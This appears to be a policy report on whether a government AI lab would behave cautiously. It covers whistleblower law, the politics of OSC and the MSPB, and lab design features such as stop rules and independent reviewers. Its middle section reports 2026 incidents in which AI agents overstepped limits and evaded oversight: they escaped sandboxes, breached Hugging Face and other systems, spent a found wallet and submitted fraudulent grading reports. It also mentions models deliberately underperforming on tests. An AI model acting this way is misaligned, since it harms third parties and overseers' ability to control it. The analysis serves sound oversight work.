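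These figures are rough. The survey measured what people believed, and an employee who gets a poor rating after a complaint may blame the complaint when the real reason was her work. She may also never learn that she lost a promotion because of her complaint. The question covered wasted money as well as danger, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The one-third figure applies only to people who thought others had identified them, so it isn't the risk for everyone who reports something. The survey also dates from 2010, before the 2012 law and the upheavals of 2025.

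Agencies find retaliation far less often than employees believe it happens. The Department of Homeland Security confirms only 0.35 per cent of retaliation complaints, according to POGO. The true rate of retaliation probably lies between employees' estimates and agencies' findings, but that range is too wide to be of much use.

Fear of punishment may not be the main reason employees don't report danger. In 2010, employees told the MSPB that a danger to people's lives would matter more to their decision than any punishment or reward for themselves. Whether the agency would act on the report also mattered more to them than the risk of reprisal. People may overestimate their own courage when they answer a survey. Still, these answers fit the behavior of controllers at Washington's Reagan airport, who were willing to report close calls for years while senior managers did little about them. If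 a state lab fully protected its engineers from punishment but ignored their reports, they might eventually stop reporting.

### Who runs OSC and the MSPB?

President Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Dellinger sued, briefly returned to office and dropped the case in March after an appeals court let the dismissal take effect. Trump temporarily put Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs, in charge of OSC. This was a conflict of interest, since OSC gets more complaints from his department than from any other. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, soon replaced him.

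Charles Baldis ran the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) on Greer's behalf from April 2025. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved him as Special Counsel by seven votes to five in July 2026 (*Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee Record*, 2026), and the full Senate confirmed him in August (OSC, *Senate Confirms Charles Baldis as Special Counsel of OSC*, 2026).

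The MSPB fared worse for a while. It has three seats and needs two members to rule on appeals from its judges' decisions. Trump dismissed Cathy Harris, a Democrat, in February 2025, and another member retired that month. Court orders put Harris back temporarily, but by April the board had too few members to rule. Its regional judges kept deciding cases, but the board could not review their decisions. It had also been unable to rule from 2017 to 2022, when about 3,800 cases piled up.

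The Senate restored the Merit Systems Protection Board's quorum in October 2025 by confirming James Woodruff, a former lawyer at the Department of Veterans Affairs (FedManager, *MSPB Quorum Restored after Confirmation of James Woodruff*). In August 2026, Woodruff became chairman and Henry Kerner, a fellow Republican, became vice-chairman, while the third seat stayed empty (FedManager, *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies*).

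The board has only two members, so it can't decide a case if one of them stands aside. This matters especially for whistleblowers, because Kerner was Special Counsel from 2017 to 2023 and has stood aside from cases that his old office handled. Woodruff might have to do the same in cases from the veterans' department, which accounted for 71 of the 396 appeals of judges' decisions that the board ruled on in fiscal year 2025. When a member stands aside, the employee may have to wait for a third member or accept the original judge's decision without a review.

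The Supreme Court has since made it easier for presidents to dismiss officials like Harris. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, it ruled six to three that Trump could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without a legally recognised reason. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains that almost nothing remains of the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. Congress may now shield only an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", though the justices treated the Federal Reserve differently because of its history. Mint's *US Supreme Court backs Trump's firing of FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter* lists the MSPB among the bodies whose independence relied on the old precedent.

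A lawyer might still argue that the MSPB is more like a court than the trade commission is. Unless that argument succeeds, a president can remove board members whose rulings he dislikes. He can also remove the Special Counsel. In January 2025 Trump dismissed at least 17 inspectors general, and a judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. If a state AI lab were the president's favourite project, the engineer's complaint would go to people who could lose their jobs for taking her side. Defenders of the ruling would answer that somebody has to be accountable to voters for OSC too, and that an independent Special Counsel could also be lazy or biased. Both points are fair, but an engineer who had accused the president's own appointees would still be at risk.

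### What OSC's own figures show

The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) referred 23 whistleblower disclosures for investigation in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*. Critics of OSC under its new leaders have cited a law firm's calculation, repeated by POGO, that it referred only 27 of 2,535 disclosures that year, but 27 was the figure for 2022.

The correct number makes the critics' point slightly stronger, since 23 out of 2,535 is about 0.9 per cent. But OSC also referred few disclosures before Trump returned to office. It referred 27 out of 928 in 2022 (2.9 per cent) and 28 out of 1,757 in 2024 (1.6 per cent). The share fell in 2025 mainly because disclosures rose by 44 per cent, while referrals fell by only five. Many of the additional disclosures may have been weak or outside OSC's remit, and OSC can also pass on concerns informally.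 However, POGO reports that OSC lowered its target from 60 referrals in 2024 to 20 in 2026, which doesn't suggest that it plans to refer more.

The results for retaliation cases look similar. OSC obtained favourable outcomes in 219 whistleblower retaliation cases in 2025, compared with 223 in 2021. These included settlements, reinstatements and temporary halts to dismissals. Over the same period, the number of complaints it closed about all kinds of improper personnel decisions rose from 2,390 to 6,210. Many of the new complaints probably came from recently hired employees whom the administration had dismissed in large numbers. OSC challenged those dismissals under Dellinger but defended them under his successors.

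In *OSC delivered record results for federal employees in fiscal 2026*, Baldis claims that OSC had some of the strongest results in its history that year, even though a government shutdown sent its employees home for 43 days. He takes this as evidence that the system still works. In 2025 OSC also began recommending cash rewards for useful disclosures. It decided what to do with 97 per cent of disclosures within the legal limit of 45 days. But OSC had only 123 employees for about two million federal workers, and its budget had not grown since 2024. About ten people worked in the unit that reviews disclosures. They would have to fit in a technical warning about an AI model among some 2,500 other disclosures, and few of these reviewers are likely to know much about AI.

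OSC clearly still helps whistleblowers, though some of its critics imply otherwise. But most of its cases don't involve whistleblowers who embarrassed the White House, so its overall totals don't show whether it would help one who did.

### Would she be safer at an AI company?

Most federal whistleblower laws protect private-sector employees only if they report particular offences, such as securities fraud. An AI engineer who reports a danger that involves no legal violation may have no federal protection. California partly filled this gap in September 2025 with a law that also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents.

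The California law forbids companies that train the most powerful models from retaliating against employees who report danger, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk". That is roughly a risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. She can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over her, among others. The largest companies must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

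If the company punishes the engineer, she can sue in state court. She has to show that her report was a contributing factor, and the company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. The burden of proof is divided the same way for federal employees. But the law doesn't cover freelance contractors or employees who don't work on safety, so a programmer who discovered the danger by chance would have to rely on weaker general laws. The law also wouldn't protect the engineer if she went to a journalist, and it might not cover reports of a serious fault that seemed likely to injure only 20 people.

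The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with supporters from both parties. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report a security weakness that could let someone steal an AI system, a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They would complain to the Labor Department and could ask for a jury trial if it did not decide within 180 days. Those who won could get their jobs back with double back pay, and companies could not use secrecy agreements or compulsory arbitration to take these rights away. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of November 2026, and like the contractors' bill it will lapse on 3 January.

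On paper, a career civil servant has broader rights than the California engineer. She can report waste and abuse as well as catastrophic danger, and she can speak to the press about anything that isn't secret. But in a government AI lab, almost everything important would be secret, and her manager could force her out by having her clearance revoked. The company engineer doesn't usually need a clearance, and California's governor, who appoints the state's judges, does not run the lab she is complaining about. A safety researcher who left a San Francisco company for a classified government project could lose her right to sue her employer when she gained access to its most dangerous work.

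## How have AI companies and the US government behaved when AI went wrong?

People who expect a state AI lab to be cautious usually mean it would be more cautious than the companies that would otherwise do the work. The United States has no state lab, but in 2026 several companies' AI agents broke into other people's computers, and senior officials had to decide how much freedom to give those companies.

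### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could break into computer systems and had relaxed their safeguards for the tests. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents.

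On 12 May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages on an internal system. On 26 May, one of them reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed both behaviours that month. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alarm and staff traced it to the agents' message board, but the employees on call decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

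The agents overloaded the internal system on 4 July and it failed. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' messages. The tests then started again. The leaders who handled the failure did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although their colleagues had seen signs of it in May. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

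Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its role only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

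OpenAI disclosed the attack quickly, two days after discovering it, but its staff had seen the first signs about seven weeks before the discovery. Government agencies have lost warnings in similar ways, as the Centers for Disease Control did after its flu accident. OpenAI is young and rich and has a reputation for avoiding bureaucracy, so its failure suggests that warnings get lost between teams in many kinds of organisation.

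The decision on 27 June is a better example for judging the argument about timid civil servants. A nervous official on call might have stopped the test, since a day's delay would have done her little harm. But OpenAI thought the agents' search for weaknesses was part of what the test measured, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). An official could have given the same explanation for letting the test run, and could easily have defended it.

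### Who took the blame?

OpenAI called its agents' attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It admitted that it could have responded sooner to earlier signals, and that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions. It also asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but only the events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates left out the warnings of May and June. A company trying to avoid blame would probably have chosen similar dates, although OpenAI described the earlier warnings in its own report.

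Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and objects to "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI. The objection is partly about blame, because people who think of the agents as rogues may pay less attention to the managers who chose to test dangerous models in a weak environment. British ministers could blame an exam board or a computer supplier, but an AI developer can also blame the AI.

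A state lab's director could also blame the AI. Jay Clayton, who leads the president's AI task force, has at least rejected that excuse from companies. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites, according to MeriTalk.

No court has ruled on Bonta's allegations. As an elected politician, he can gain from looking tough on an unpopular industry. But he also took some risk, because California attracted $366 billion of AI venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

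### Incidents that companies found months later

OpenAI took longer to notice most of its other incidents. In June, its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

In mid-October OpenAI published four more cases, all from June. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had learned of three only in August or September. In one case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had denied it access. Another AI model, which was grading the work, marked some of the answers correct. In another case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task.

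Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta also admitted that its models had hacked real systems. Both disclosures came within weeks of OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's embarrassment made the two companies search their own records or made it riskier to stay quiet about what they already knew.

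| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI agents enter the Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September |
| OpenAI model spends money from a wallet it found | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |

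Fear of blame probably has little to do with the delay between an incident and its discovery, since people can't hide what they haven't noticed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on the models its own staff were using and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools. A government lab whose managers feared blame could easily make the same mistake.

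The gap between discovery and disclosure is better evidence of how the company behaved, because the company controlled it. OpenAI waited at least ten days, and possibly almost six weeks, before telling Australia about the portal. It may have needed some of that time to find out what its agents had done. Until OpenAI told them, the Australians didn't know to check for damage.

OpenAI has since become more open. In September, it published its first six reports under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On 6 October, one of its AI graders tried to submit fraudulent reports, and OpenAI had disclosed this by 16 October. No federal law required it to publish any of these cases.

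But OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and it had made only 27 of those cases public, according to Infobae. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed attacks. Many may have done no harm. Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling, saying it answered his first demand for documents with a 14-page letter about events that were already public. OpenAI's spokesman called its effort to understand the incidents broad and transparent.

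It is hard to use these numbers to compare companies fairly with a government lab. People outside OpenAI know about the 80 cases because a state official could demand information from a private company and publish the answer. He would be far less likely to get an answer from a classified federal programme. If a secret lab lost control of its agents 80 times, the public might hear of none of those cases, and the lab would look much safer than OpenAI. A low count could be a bad sign, as in Edmondson's hospital units.

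### Why the companies paused

Competition was the main reason Anthropic became less cautious in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is reasonable if a pause would only let a less careful company take the lead. But the leading companies are usually close together, so the new policy might rarely require a pause.

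In August, OpenAI put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. The company's stated reasons for pausing were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety policy.

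OpenAI said the pause brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitored. Experts thought the computing for the investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August the company also moved about a quarter of the engineers who ran its production systems to security work, according to a source cited in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation.

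Staff had been asking for better security for years. Five people told Reuters that employees had taken their concerns to OpenAI's executives and board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who now predicts a government AGI project, had warned colleagues in 2023 that China might obtain the company's technology. These warnings were mostly about theft and leaks rather than escaping agents. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects on separate, restricted systems. Still, the company seems to have moved the engineers only after a widely known attack.

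The law probably mattered less in August. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the attack only in the week after the company announced its pause. The fines in the California case would also be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per defendant per violation, so if a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, each of the two OpenAI organisations would pay about $200,000, much less than the investigation cost. But a court could count violations differently or make OpenAI give up profits. An order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more than any fine.

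After its own breaches, Anthropic also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These pauses came after damage had been done, so they don't show that the company would have stopped for a warning alone.

OpenAI's second big pause was shorter. An agent escaped during training on 20 September, and five days later the company announced a halt to training and testing of its most advanced models. On the same day, it disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026). Bonta claims that the pause lasted only five days and that work had resumed by 1 October. Five days may be enough to close one security gap, but it is very little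 time to find out why a model keeps looking for gaps. The announcement got far more attention than the return to work, so OpenAI could benefit from looking cautious without giving up much research.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably keep to what it was allowed to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold, before it had hurt any member of the public. In July, OpenAI reported that it had done something similar on a smaller scale after staff saw unwanted behaviour in a model designed to work alone for long periods. It cut off internal access, wrote new tests and improved the safeguards before letting staff use the model again.

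Concern for its reputation could explain OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 just as well as concern for safety. After the summer's news, another accident involving one of its models would have been very damaging, and everyone would have known whom to blame. An official afraid of blame would have had the same reason to hold the model back. In this case, fear of embarrassment and concern for the public favored the same decision, and a private company responded.

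Some people inside the companies want to go slower than their employers do. Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress will cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in September for the industry to pace its development of new models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Executives may sincerely want everyone to slow down but refuse to do it alone. Employees have less to lose from slowing down, though many own shares in their company.

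In November, OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. The groups include METR and Apollo Research, which will look for signs that models are sabotaging their makers' work. But Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons, according to Inc. Russia. A government lab could give inspectors more access, or use secrecy to deny them access.

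### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

In the federal government's first big dispute with an AI company in 2026, the Pentagon wanted a version of Anthropic's model without the guardrails that prevented its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. In February the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the department and its partners from using Anthropic's products, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

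The Pentagon could argue that elected leaders, and the officials who answer to them, should decide how the military uses its tools. Many people who distrust AI companies would agree in principle. And because the dispute was about how to use a finished model, it doesn't show that the Pentagon would be careless when training one.

The dispute does show that a state lab would lack the independence that let Anthropic refuse. Anthropic was a separate organisation with other customers, which is also part of the reason the public heard about the disagreement. If the Pentagon owned the lab, a researcher who objected to removing the guardrails would be arguing with her own department. Her superiors could overrule her in private, and she could then obey or resign.

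### The three weeks when Washington stopped a model

The government was more cautious than Anthropic when researchers at Amazon found a way to make the company's new model, Claude Fable 5, produce dangerous material about weaknesses in software, according to American Companies' *Trump administration lifts export controls on Anthropic Claude*. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked at Anthropic. Anthropic blocked everyone to make sure it complied, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

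No earlier government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model. The department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of tests. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit access to its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

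This is the best evidence from 2026 that American officials will stop a model. They acted fast, accepted a large cost to a leading American company and let the model return once the fault had been dealt with. But the model was somebody else's product. The Commerce Department had not promised anyone a new model by the summer, so its officials would not have had to explain a delay in their own work. If the government had built Fable 5 itself, the same officials would have had to weigh the fault against their own deadline.

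The danger was also easy to understand, because outside researchers had documented it and officials could imagine foreign hackers exploiting it. The order targeted foreigners, so the department seems to have worried mainly about who might use the model rather than whether the model would obey anyone. When OpenAI lost control of its agents the next month and they attacked Hugging Face, the company decided for itself how long to pause.

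### Could political leaders overrule cautious officials?

President Trump puts staying ahead of China and keeping the economic gains from AI above the public's worries about it, and he has called fears of AI a "hoax", according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). He also dismissed Amodei's call for pacing, blaming "negative forces" for such concerns.

Trump's main response to the summer's incidents was an accord that he and six technology companies signed at the White House in late September. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their AI from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". A company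 that breaks it might get bad press, but the accord gives no official the power to stop a training run.

The task force he announced on 4 October could recommend something stronger. Its head, Clayton, is a lawyer who used to run the federal agency that regulates the stock market. He has said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that it should do this while "not holding people back". At its first meeting, the task force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The task force's report is due around 1 February 2027.

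Trump announced that the task force reports to him and his chief of staff (Townhall, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). Clayton, one of its leaders, said that "the risk of not being first is high". Another leader, Scott Kupor, heads the personnel office behind the rule that makes it easier to dismiss career staff in policy jobs. If these officials also oversaw a government lab, they would mainly fear coming second, even if the lab's engineers were as timid as its supporters hope.

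Cautious staff could still make a state lab safer under a president who wanted it to hurry, because political leaders never hear about most decisions. The president would not have known about an alarm like the one on 27 June. Someone on call would have decided whether to stop the test, and if she had stopped it, Hugging Face might have escaped the attack. Civil servants could also decide which tests to monitor and who may connect a computer to the internet.

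For a long pause, however, the director would probably have to ask the White House, because halting the lab's largest training run for three months would cost a lot of money and might let China catch up. She could argue that the model was unsafe, but a president who thought such fears were a hoax could order her to continue or replace her with someone who would. The government's behaviour in 2026 therefore gives little reason to hope that career officials would make the most important decisions.

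The same control could lead to more caution under a president who was worried about AI. The evidence from 2026 comes from one administration, and a different president might have backed the calls for pacing.

Congress might push a state lab towards caution too, although it would have trouble forcing the current president to accept binding rules. Wiblin notes that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, but overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Congress would have more influence over a state lab's budget, since presidents find it hard to veto the bills that fund the government. For example, it could refuse to pay for a new computing centre until outsiders had tested the lab's last model.

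Voters have given politicians reasons to be careful. According to Wiblin, four in five Americans want safety rules for AI even if these slow development, and only 2 per cent think AI is advancing too slowly. But fear of blame did not make Trump more cautious as the incidents accumulated. A president can ignore an unpopular risk for a long time if voters are angrier about something else, and AI was at best the fourth or fifth most important reason for the voters' backlash in November.

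## How could a state AI lab be designed so that fear of blame serves safety?

An official with bad news weighs how much reporting it would hurt her career against how much being caught hiding it would. Suppose the lab fires anyone it catches hiding a danger, and reporting one would cause a delay that hurt her career a fifth as much as being fired. She would be better off keeping quiet unless the chance of getting caught was above 20 per cent. If the lab protected people who caused delays in good faith, so that the delay hurt her only a twentieth as much as being fired, she would be better off reporting the danger once that chance rose above 5 per cent.

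The founders of a state AI lab could therefore make hidden problems easier to discover, punish silence more heavily or make bad news less risky to report. Heavier penalties for accidents would do less, since an official can lose her career only once, however large the disaster. Heavier penalties for silence also have a drawback, because they give someone who has already kept quiet for a week a strong reason to keep quiet for good. The lab should therefore treat a late report much more leniently than a problem that somebody else uncovers.

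### A plan for a single government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, assumes that the US government has put all AGI development under its direct control, and asks how to make such a project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should do this. She wants the project to keep measuring how hard it is to control systems smarter than people, to stay willing to give up the race, and to plan from the start for what happens once AGI exists.

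Her seven safety features are channels for reporting danger, procedures for pausing, a board that can refuse permission, separate teams for audits and risk estimates, an office that studies rival countries, research on verifying international agreements, and limits on using AI to speed up the lab's own research. The office that studies rivals would be separate from the teams building AGI, because those teams might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. An honest estimate of that progress would weaken the director's best excuse for skipping a precaution.

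The technical teams would have to report at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also have to report whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list or "effective compute" grew by a set factor. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in efficiency. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's safety policy called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If a lab's next model used 64 times as much effective compute as its last, OpenAI's rule would require six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

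Fixed triggers make a missing report easier to notice. If a report is due on Friday and doesn't arrive, the people expecting it can ask why. They wouldn't know to ask about a warning that an engineer was free to keep to herself. Hastings-Woodhouse would also require reports well before a model became dangerous enough to stop. A manager could then pass on bad news without automatically halting his own project.

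For emergencies, she would copy CRITIC, a system American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In the version she describes, any official could write a message, and the National Security Agency sent it to every recipient at once. Managers at NASA could decide to handle a warning at their own level. Nobody at the lab could do that once the director, the auditors and the White House had all received the message, and none of those recipients could later claim not to have known.

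An engineer who disagrees with a decision needs a slower process. Several agencies have dissent channels, but some only make sure that leaders hear an objection. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, in which a panel of three, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical dispute and the employee can appeal. A surrogate can argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous, though this would help little if only six people knew about the experiment. Because the panel has to rule, a manager can't acknowledge an objection and then ignore it. The process would take up the time of the lab's best researchers, and people would stop using it if the panels always sided with managers.

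Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to consider stating that whistleblower law covers dissent channels, because it is unclear whether existing law does. She also suggests relaxing the requirement that contractors report a "substantial and specific danger" to be protected. They would instead need only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This would protect an engineer who can't say when a model might escape control. But almost any safety complaint might make a catastrophe slightly less likely, so the looser test could also protect people who just disagree with a lawful policy. Congress could limit that problem by applying the test only to disclosures made to people with the right clearances.

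### Stop rules fixed before the results

A stop rule specifies a test result that halts work, and the lab has to adopt it before anyone knows what the test will show. A director who gets that result then has to defend a decision to continue, rather than her own judgement in pausing.

Hastings-Woodhouse would add checkpoints before and after the first long stage of training, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets access to new systems. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to convince a supermajority of the board that continuing was safe. She would also let any member of staff halt a training run immediately, as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, which would limit the damage a saboteur could do.

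The lab could tolerate false alarms only if it resolved them quickly. Suppose 500 people work on one large training run and each halts it once every two years. The lab would lose 250 hours a year, or about 3 per cent of its training time, if each halt lasted an hour, and more than two-thirds of its training time if each lasted a day.

Stop rules weaken when people change them under pressure. A director whose model scores 19 on a test with a limit of 20 will be tempted to raise the limit to 30 before the next test, or to call the next training run an update that needs no test. The lab could require the board to approve any looser limit, and apply the new limit only to later models. It would also have to set in advance how many attempts the model gets and which tools it can use, since engineers can lower a score by testing less thoroughly. These rules would not help if the model deliberately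 did badly on the test.

Hastings-Woodhouse's rules could slow AI development a great deal. She accepts that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that following her rules would delay AGI until scientists learned how to make one. People who think losing to China would be as bad as an accident will see this delay as a reason to reject the plan, while others will see it as the plan's main attraction.

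### Engineers who don't answer for the schedule

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, investigators wanted NASA to have a technical authority with its own money and no responsibility for deadlines. A state AI lab could have a similar authority, whose engineers would set safety requirements and decide on every exception. Congress would fund it separately, and only its head could promote its staff. A reviewer there would gain nothing from an early launch and could lose her reputation over a fault she had missed.

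The closest equivalents in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan are two teams inside the project. One would audit the project's safety work, perhaps under a special inspector general like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. The other would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint but have no say in whether to continue. In a 1983 report, the National Research Council warned that people who both estimate a risk and decide what to do about it may distort the estimate. The Council did not recommend separate staff, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate them but have them meet regularly, for example every week.

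These engineers could become too cautious, since nobody would blame them for a late model. The board should therefore be able to overrule them, as long as its members sign a written statement of their reasons. The opposite danger is that the engineers' sign-off becomes a formality. Nobody has a reliable method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, so a figure like 0.4 per cent might only make a guess look respectable. Qualified people are also scarce, and many would come from the project or hope to return to an AI company.

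A separate budget protects the lab's technical authority only if the president can't withhold it. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the Trump administration dismissed inspectors general and, in 2025, put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates them. If a president withheld the technical authority's funding, its rules would remain in place but nobody would be there to apply them.

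### An investigator that doesn't assign fault

An engineer who expects a lawsuit will tell investigators as little as she can. Two bills would create boards to find out why serious cyber incidents happen. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which two members of the House introduced on 18 November 2026, would put its board inside the government's cybersecurity agency. The board would have no enforcement power, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

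Senator Edward Markey's bill would create an independent five-member board with the power to subpoena evidence. The board would have to publish its findings, investigate near misses and run a voluntary, anonymised reporting system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. But the bill covers "federal civilian" and non-government systems, so it probably wouldn't cover a lab run by the Pentagon.

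An investigator like this makes it safer for officials to be honest. It also makes hiding problems riskier, because officials know that an outsider may later reconstruct what they did. A promise about liability isn't enough, because most engineers fear their managers more than a court. The lab would also need a rule against using engineers' statements to discipline them. A separate body, such as an inspector general, would still have to punish people who lied or deleted logs. Otherwise, the protection from blame would also cover people who had hidden the danger.

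Markey's board could fail to open a case, since the ROOT CAUSE Act would require a majority of its members to vote for each investigation. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, the president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them. His appointees might not want to examine his favourite project. A law for a state lab could require an investigation whenever someone broke a stop rule or a halt lasted more than a day. The investigators would need security clearances and access to the lab's most sensitive records, so each would add to the risk of a leak. They might also want computers left untouched for weeks while the lab waited to use them.

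### A classified route to Congress

In May 2025, a whistleblower filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard's own conduct. Critics accused her of keeping it from Congress, whose senior members received it on 2 February 2026. The law required Gabbard to tell the whistleblower how to contact the intelligence committees securely, even if the inspector general didn't believe the complaint. Three weeks later she still had not done so, according to a letter from two leading Democrats, published in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). When members of Congress asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint, her office refused, citing executive privilege.

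Gabbard's office denied any delay. It said the inspector general's office had found the complaint not credible and that classified details had made the review much harder (Klepper, 2026, *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*). Even if the complaint was baseless, the person it accused controlled a step the whistleblower needed.

A state lab could remove that step by giving every employee, on her first day, instructions for contacting the committees securely. Complaints would go to the inspector general and both committees at the same time, and the agency's head could comment on them but not hold them back. An official deciding whether to hide a problem would then know that people outside her department might hear about it that week. Members of Congress would also risk blame, because others could later ask what they had done about a warning.

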